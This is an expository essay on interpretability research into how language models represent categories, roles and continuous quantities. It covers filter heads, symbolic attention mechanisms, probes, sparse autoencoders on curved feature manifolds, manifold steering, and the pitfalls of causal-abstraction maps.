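Word vectors can show that a model distinguishes fruit from vehicles, but not how it uses the distinction. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3.3 70B uses such distinctions. A typical prompt contains the list "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", followed by a request to find the fruit.

An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions. Researchers found heads in the middle layers that, at the end of the prompt, put most of their weight on the item that met a condition, such as "is a fruit". They proposed that in these filter heads, the query encodes the condition and each key encodes what the item is.

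Researchers copied the queries from a prompt about fruit into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list. If the queries carry the condition, the model should pick the fruit in the new list. It did so 86% of the time when they copied the queries of 79 attention heads, fewer than 2% of the model's total. When they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of trials.

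The condition could transfer between languages and between different layouts of the list. Heads found with prompts about objects also worked for people's professions (84%), less well for landmarks in a given country (58%) and people's nationalities (50%), and hardly at all for rhymes (4%). When the prompt first told the model to recall the nationalities or countries, success rose by about ten percentage points. The heads therefore seem to need keys that already contain the relevant meaning, and they do not carry out every test that can be described in words.

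On questions the model had answered correctly, disabling the 79 heads reduced its accuracy at finding the one matching item from 100% to 22.5%. Disabling 79 random heads reduced it only to 99.6%.

When the question comes before the list, the model can instead check each item as it reads it and store the result with the item. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the activations for each item with those from a text that contained the item but no question. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. They also replaced an incorrect item's activations with those from a prompt in which that item was the right answer. When the question came first, the model then chose that item.

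### Whether a selection is a set

A standard way to define a set is to select the members of a collection that meet a condition, and set theory guarantees that such a set always exists. The filter heads' queries, however, encode the condition, which is different from the set it picks out. In the list "peach, bus, phone", "is a fruit" and "is edible" both pick out the set {peach}, but they can pick out different items in other lists.

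Another of Sen Sharma's experiments distinguishes a condition, such as "is a fruit", from the set of items that meet it. The researchers copied queries from prompts where the model had to find a fruit in a list without any. The copied queries made the model choose the fruit in a new list 80% of the time. The set of fruits in the original list was empty, just like the set of vehicles in a list without vehicles, so it contained nothing about fruit. The queries must therefore have carried the condition.

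The heads support one operation that resembles the union of two sets. When the researchers added the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle", the model picked the item that was a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of trials. But a union contains each member only once, while adding two queries should give extra weight to an item that meets both conditions. Each test list had only one item that met either condition, so the experiment could not test this.

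A model that represented the selected items as a set should also be able to use the set's size. Disabling the heads most involved in counting reduced accuracy at counting the matching items only from 100% to 90%. In a similar test, accuracy at determining whether any item matched fell only to 99%. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that counting relies on other components they have not identified. One likely reason is that attention weights always add up to one. A head that divides its weight among three peaches passes on much the same average as one that divides it between two, so the number is lost unless another part of the model encodes it.

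The stored ticks are closer to a set, because each item in the list is either marked or unmarked. They could provide the definite members that a set-theoretic representation needs. But the experiment inserted only one tick at a time, so it does not show that the model can treat several ticked items as one group or compare two such groups.

### Roles that any word can fill

Whether a word belongs to the category "fruit" depends on its meaning, whereas a symbol in the strict sense should work whatever its value. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for symbols of this kind in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model two examples of a pattern in arbitrary words, such as "cup river cup" and "stone lamp stone", followed by an unfinished third, "moss key". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "moss". With the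 pattern ABB ("cup river river"), it would be "key". The model was right 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the task in turn:

1. In early layers, heads at the third word of each example look back to the matching earlier word. They pass on its position in the example rather than the word, so "cup" becomes "the same as the first", or A.
2. In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt look back at these results and predict that the next item should be another A.
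3. In later layers, heads find the word that fills the role of A in the unfinished example and retrieve "moss".

The main difficulty is separating a role from the word that fills it. Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "cup river cup" and "river cup cup". Both end in "cup", but it is A in the first and B in the second. Copying activations between such prompts shifted the model towards the answer that the other rule would give, and did so at the layers and positions that the account predicts. The final word was the same in both prompts, so it cannot have caused the effect. Disabling heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas in a control they had to disable almost all of the model's heads for the same result.

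A role like A can be thought of as a minimal category, in which any word can be a member and members share only their position. The model's representation of the role was not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads mostly reflected the role but retained some information about the word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

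In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on a similar task to investigate where such roles come from. To test for roles, they changed the activations at the third word of the example from the average for A to the average for B, or the reverse, and measured how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. With two rules, networks trained on 50 or 100 different words almost never switched, while those trained on 500 or more nearly always did. With 100 words, raising the number of rules from two to ten increased how often they switched from 5% to 95%.

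The networks with 100 words and two rules had still learned the task. They seem to have relied at first on statistics about individual words, and the swaps began to work only after much longer training. The design of the network mattered less, since the swaps also worked in networks with altered attention and even in a plain MLP. However, Li and Webb's transformers solved the later steps differently from Llama, by rotating the stored roles.

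In another experiment, some words appeared only as A during training and others only as B. As more words were restricted in this way, the success rate of the swaps fell from 98% to nearly 0%, although the networks still scored almost perfectly on familiar kinds of problem. Ordinary text restricts words in a similar way, since "robin" nearly always refers to a bird. A model could learn a great deal about birds from such associations between words, without a symbol for "bird" that is independent of its members. However, fixed associations don't always prevent a model from learning a general rule. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies failed when the test reversed the words' usual roles, but networks with larger vocabularies succeeded even when every word had kept a single role in training.

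## What probes, sparse features and interventions can and cannot show

Nobody can read a count, a category or a role like A directly from a list of activations, so researchers fit linear probes, search for sparse features or intervene on the activations. Each method requires an assumption about how the activations represent the variable. With a linear probe, researchers assume that a weighted sum of activations gives its value. With a sparse dictionary, they assume that activations are sums of a few separate directions, each either absent or present to some degree. When they intervene, they assume that they know which part of the activations holds the variable, or that they have a map that finds it. All three methods can give clean results even when the assumption is false.

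### Readable values and stored values

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two meanings of the claim that a network represents something "linearly". Linear representation is about how features are stored: the activation vector is a sum of each feature's value multiplied by a fixed vector for that feature. Linear accessibility means that a feature's value can be read from the activations by taking a weighted sum of them.

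Suppose a vector with two entries stores how much a text is about cats along (1, 0) and how happy the text is along (1, 1). A text with a cat value of 2 and a happiness of 3 has the vector 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3). The second entry alone gives the happiness. To get the cat value, a probe has to subtract the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). These weights point in a different direction from (1, 0), which stores the cat value, because the probe's output must not change with happiness.

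The difference between the storage and probe directions matters when changing the text. Adding the storage vector (1, 0) raises the cat value by 1 without changing the happiness. Adding the probe's weights gives (6, 2), which raises the cat value from 2 to 4 but lowers the happiness from 3 to 2. Garg and colleagues prove that the two directions can even be almost perpendicular, although they must line up if all the vectors have a length close to 1. This difference may be one reason pushing activations along a probe's direction almost never changed the answer in the six open models that counted strings of identical items.

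A value can also be stored along a straight line without being readable by a linear probe. Networks seem to hold far more features than they have dimensions, so the vectors that store them overlap, and a probe for one feature picks up a little of every other active feature. If at most k of m possible features are active at once, a suitable non-linear method can recover all of them from about k log(m/k) dimensions. Linear probes need about k² log m, give or take a logarithmic factor. The k² arises because the overlaps add up, so each has to stay below about 1/k of the tolerable error, and the overlap between random directions shrinks only with the square root of the number of dimensions. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

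A linear probe can succeed even when the values don't lie on a straight line. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a simple example in which each value z between 0 and 1 is represented by the point (√(1 − z²), z) on a quarter circle. A linear probe can recover z exactly from the second coordinate, although no three of the points lie on a line.

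A network can benefit from representing z along a curve rather than a straight line. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input. If the values lie along a straight line, every weighted sum rises or falls steadily with z, but if the values lie on a curve that bends through more dimensions, a weighted sum can also produce z² or a peak at some middle value. Modell and colleagues' construction needs p + 2 dimensions for weighted sums to produce every polynomial of degree p.

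They found such a curve in GPT-2's activations for the years from 1900 to 1999. It winds through several dimensions, but the order of the years along it matches the calendar almost exactly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. They also prove that if the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on how far apart the values are, then distances along the curve, though not necessarily straight-line distances, are proportional to distances between the values.

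Even if a network stores a value and a probe can read it, the network may not use it. Probes could read the correct length of a list from models that reported the wrong length.

### A circle cut into arcs

A sparse dictionary suits things that are either present or absent, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) tested a continuous quantity by training sparse autoencoders to reconstruct points on a circle, with a penalty for using many directions at once. Dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 directions divided the circle into arcs, with each direction active on only part of the circle. Adding directions made the arcs shorter and lowered the loss slightly, and this improvement continued until the dictionary had dozens of directions.

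Suppose the circle stood for the time of day. Someone reading the texts that activate each of four directions might label the directions "morning", "afternoon", "evening" and "night". With 24 directions, the labels might be times such as "around three o'clock". Both sets of labels would describe the texts accurately but suggest sharp categories where the network has a continuous scale. The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are similarly pieces of a curve, although dictionaries of different sizes happened to divide it in similar places.

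A dictionary can also represent every point on a circle with two perpendicular directions and their opposites. One direction alone would not identify a value, but the small group together would represent the whole circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish this global solution from the local one with arcs. They find that sparse autoencoders mix the two, which they call dilution, so a researcher gets neither a compact group of directions nor a clean series of arcs.

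Even so, sparse dictionaries helped to reveal these shapes. Many earlier studies treated each feature as a single direction, present or absent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) challenged this, using a test based on sparse autoencoders to find circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months, for example to work out what day comes two days after Monday. Modell and colleagues later plotted the days and months from Mistral in three dimensions and found that the loops also bend up and down, which the original flat plots had hidden.

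Continuous quantities may also use up a dictionary's capacity. One more arc on a very common circle saves a little error on a great many inputs, while a direction for a rare feature saves a lot of error on very few. To find out which is worth more, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the error on each feature falls as n^(−β) when it has n directions. If β is smaller than α, a dictionary with N directions discovers a number of features proportional to

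N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, the exponent is 0.8, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, a single continuous feature was enough to limit a dictionary of 100 million directions to finding 3 million features. It was the most common feature, and all the others were either present or absent.

Nobody knows whether continuous quantities take up much of a dictionary in real models, because the true frequencies and shapes of those models' features are unknown. Michaud and colleagues found that the dictionaries stopped dividing the circle into ever shorter arcs when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. If real features vary in strength like this, continuous quantities may not take up much of a dictionary.

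### Halfway between two values

Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations, a method known as steering. The vector is usually the difference between two averages, such as the average activations for Monday and for Thursday, and researchers can add any fraction of it. This moves the activations along a straight line, so steering can fail when the model's representations lie on a curve.

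If values lie on a circle of radius 1, those at 0° and 90° are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.5, 0.5). This point is at 45°, the correct angle for a value halfway between them, but it is only 0.71 from the centre. The average of the values at 0° and 180° is the centre, (0, 0), which has no angle and so represents no value. In general, the average of two points on the circle lies at a distance from the centre equal to the cosine of half the angle between them. For values 10° apart, that distance is 0.996, so a straight line between nearby values stays close to the circle.

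The seven days of the week would be about 51° apart on an evenly spaced circle. If Monday is at 0°, then Tuesday is at 51°, Wednesday at 103° and Thursday at 154°. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through these points:

| Share of the way | Angle | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0° | 1.00 |
| 30% | 17° | 0.45 |
| 50% | 77° | 0.22 |
| 70% | 137° | 0.45 |
| 100% | 154° | 1.00 |

Monday is the closest day for the first 30% of the line, and Thursday is the closest for the last 30%. Tuesday and Wednesday are closest only in the stretch between, where the part of the vector that encodes the day is also short. The rest of the activation vector, which holds other information, keeps its full strength, so later layers receive only a weak signal about the day. Rescaling the whole vector doesn't make that signal stronger relative to the rest.

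Adding a fixed vector also cannot move every point on a circle by a quarter turn. The difference between the values at 0° and 90° is (−1, 1). Adding it to the value at 90° gives (−1, 2), which has a length of 2.24 and lies at 117°, instead of the correct (−1, 0) at 180°. Moving every value by the same angle requires a rotation, as in the boundary heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing one value's average with another's avoids both problems, because the result lands on the curve.

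### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) call jumps of this kind "teleportation" in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. They averaged the activations in layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

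Along the curve, the model's answer moved smoothly through the days in between. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

To measure how unnatural the answers became, the researchers fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gives without any interference. They defined the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as

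−log( √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + … )

which is 0 when p and q are identical. The last two columns of the table give the average distance from normal answers over the whole path. The columns before them show how well distances between activations match distances between the corresponding answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Task | Match along the curve | Match in a straight line | Distance from normal answers, curve | Distance from normal answers, straight line |
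|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this advantage follows from the design. The fitted curve runs through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday almost has to pass close to them. A test in the opposite direction is more informative. The researchers started with a smooth series of answers and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. The researchers confined the search to 32 directions in which the activations naturally vary, and this restriction also favours the curve somewhat.

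The curve can also come from the model's input rather than its training. In another experiment, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave a model the words from a long random walk across it. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet with the same layout as the grid. Moving the activations along one axis of the sheet changed only the predicted column, and moving them along the other changed only the predicted row.

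Other teams report similar results. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to shift a model's estimate of a bell curve's mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Straight-line steering moved the mean but made the distribution much wider, while steering along the curve in the model's activations preserved the width. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that a curved method beat straight-line steering in many settings, especially where the activations curved strongly. The curved method takes more computation, however, and was tested only on models with up to four billion parameters.

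Wurgaft and colleagues could fit their curves only because they already knew the order of the days, months, letters and ages. The right order for flattery or for a refusal to answer is less clear. The method in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed order. It reliably reached the intended answer on four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers. The tasks in both studies also concern the next word, so they provide little evidence about how to steer a whole conversation.

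The shape of the weekday representation is still in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the weekday circle in its title, and one of its experiments uses sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Uncertainty is hard to represent on a ring because the point halfway from Monday to Wednesday already represents Tuesday, so a model would have to represent uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday somewhere else. It could use the interior of the circle, in which case a short vector would indicate uncertainty rather than a damaged representation.

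### A map that fits any program

Interventions can show that a network uses a value, but the researchers have to know what to change. Distributed alignment search looks for it with a learned map. The map is usually a rotation, but nothing in the general definition of a match between network and program requires that. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be anything, as long as it is reversible. Their proof that any program will then fit rests on five assumptions:

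- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs leave different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
- The steps of the program can follow the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

If different inputs produce different activations, a flexible enough map can recover the exact input from the activations. It can then calculate the value the program would hold for that input, which makes it look as though the network had stored that value. After a swap, the map has to turn the new values back into activations, and the third assumption guarantees that some vector will produce the answer the program predicts. In effect, the map carries out the program, and the network only supplies a record of the input.

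The proof shows that such a map exists but not that it can be found in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on real networks. They gave models from the Pythia family sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The program has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, swapping this variable worked perfectly in untrained models with random weights. It also worked, though less well, in the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

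Rotations gave much more plausible results. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, their scores came close to perfect only at the end of training and roughly followed the model's own performance. But even a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Some programs also did not fit in practice. In small networks that compared pairs of items, a program that copied the first item scored about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers attribute this to the maps still not being flexible enough.

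### Limits, new inputs and rival programs

The simplest reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. These can still handle a variable represented as a circle, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained language model that required a non-linear map, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do contain such variables. Sutter and colleagues accept the restriction where there is independent reason to expect the model to store the variable linearly. Without such a reason, researchers who impose the restriction assume part of what the experiment is meant to test.

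*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps can link features with no causal connection and so imitate a variable that the network doesn't have. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone, however, failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexible maps. The same problem arose with the small matching networks, where two different programs fitted one network once the map was no longer limited to rotations.

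Wurgaft and colleagues suggest another way to restrict the map: fit a curve to naturally occurring activations, then use position along it as the variable. Because the program plays no part in fitting the curve, the curve cannot contain hidden calculations that make the program succeed. This method can handle quantities stored along a curve, but only if researchers know the order of their values.

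A second reply is to test the map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were not in the training data. A map that had found a general variable for word order should have handled the new names. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised.

Researchers can also compare rival programs, maps of different complexity, and trained networks with untrained ones. A program has much better support than a high score alone can give if it fits the trained network with a simple map, while its rivals and the untrained network require a complicated one. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity should count against a map. The same problem arose earlier with probes,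 when researchers worried that a powerful probe could learn the answers itself. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never settled.

These replies all concern the map. Swaps can also create unnatural activations, which is a separate problem. Suppose natural activations stay within a distance of 1 from the centre. Taking the first entry from (0.9, 0) and the second from (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that for most shapes of the natural region, swapping single entries will eventually produce points outside it if researchers try enough pairs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a related dispute, in which Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can succeed through a normally inactive pathway, and Wu and colleagues questioned how often this happens in practice. The paper also cites evidence that swaps have larger side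 effects when the old and new activations are far apart. This might explain why swaps between distant counts failed more often in the matching networks, but nobody has tested it there.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and a program agree under every corresponding intervention, their agreement may not show where the network represents each of the program's variables.

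### When a program is a good summary

Some researchers hold that a symbolic program is the right description of a network if it predicts what the network does under intervention, even though it leaves something out, as every explanation does. A pocket calculator's voltages are also continuous and vary from chip to chip, but "it adds the two numbers" is still the most useful account of what the calculator does. On this view, a graded representation that behaves like a whole number when someone swaps its value is a counter, and the curve that holds the value is a detail of construction, like the voltages.

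The opposing view is that the program leaves out the errors that matter most. A program for adding days gives only "Friday" for four days after Monday. Llama gives most of the probability to Friday and spreads much of the rest over Thursday and Saturday. Wurgaft and colleagues note that people who mistake today's date also tend to be wrong by a day. The circle explains why the errors fall on neighbouring days, which the program cannot do. Anyone who relies on a model needs to know when it will fail, and a description that is right 95% of the time may leave out those failures.

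A defender of the program can add noise so that the program occasionally returns a neighbouring day, and for many purposes this would be enough. But the noise then has to follow the order of the days, so it reintroduces the graded structure.

The calculator comparison may help decide between the two views in a particular case. A calculator's rare faults do not depend on how close two numbers are in value, because its circuits do not store close numbers in similar ways. If a network's failures also do not depend on the values involved, a program with a fixed error rate describes it well. If they depend on size, distance or closeness to a boundary, the form of the representation is affecting the behaviour, and a good description has to include it. Even then, the program may be better for predicting ordinary answers.

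### Checks on "the model represents X"

A reader can put the following questions to any claim that a model represents a number or a category:

1. Does "represents" mean that someone can read the value, that the network stores it in a particular form, or that the network uses it? A probe by itself supports only the first.
2. Did the probe work on values left out of the fitting, and did it fail when the researchers shuffled the labels? An untrained network is another useful comparison.
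3. Does something else change along with the quantity, as the length of the prompt does when the items are identical? If so, the claim needs a test that separates the two.
4. If the evidence is a labelled sparse feature, what happens just outside the range that the label describes? If a neighbouring feature takes over gradually, or a dictionary of another size draws the boundary elsewhere, the label names a piece of a continuous quantity.
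5. Did changing the activations change the behaviour in the predicted way, while a random change of the same size did not? The changed activations should also resemble ones that the network produces by itself.
6. How flexible was the map between network and program? It should work on words and values that played no part in fitting it, and it should do much worse on an untrained network or with a rival program.
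7. Which cases failed? Suppose that swaps among twenty numbers succeed 95% of the time. Every swap might have a one-in-twenty chance of failing, as it would with a slightly unreliable symbol. Or all the swaps to one of the twenty numbers might fail, in which case the network has no general counter that works for every value.
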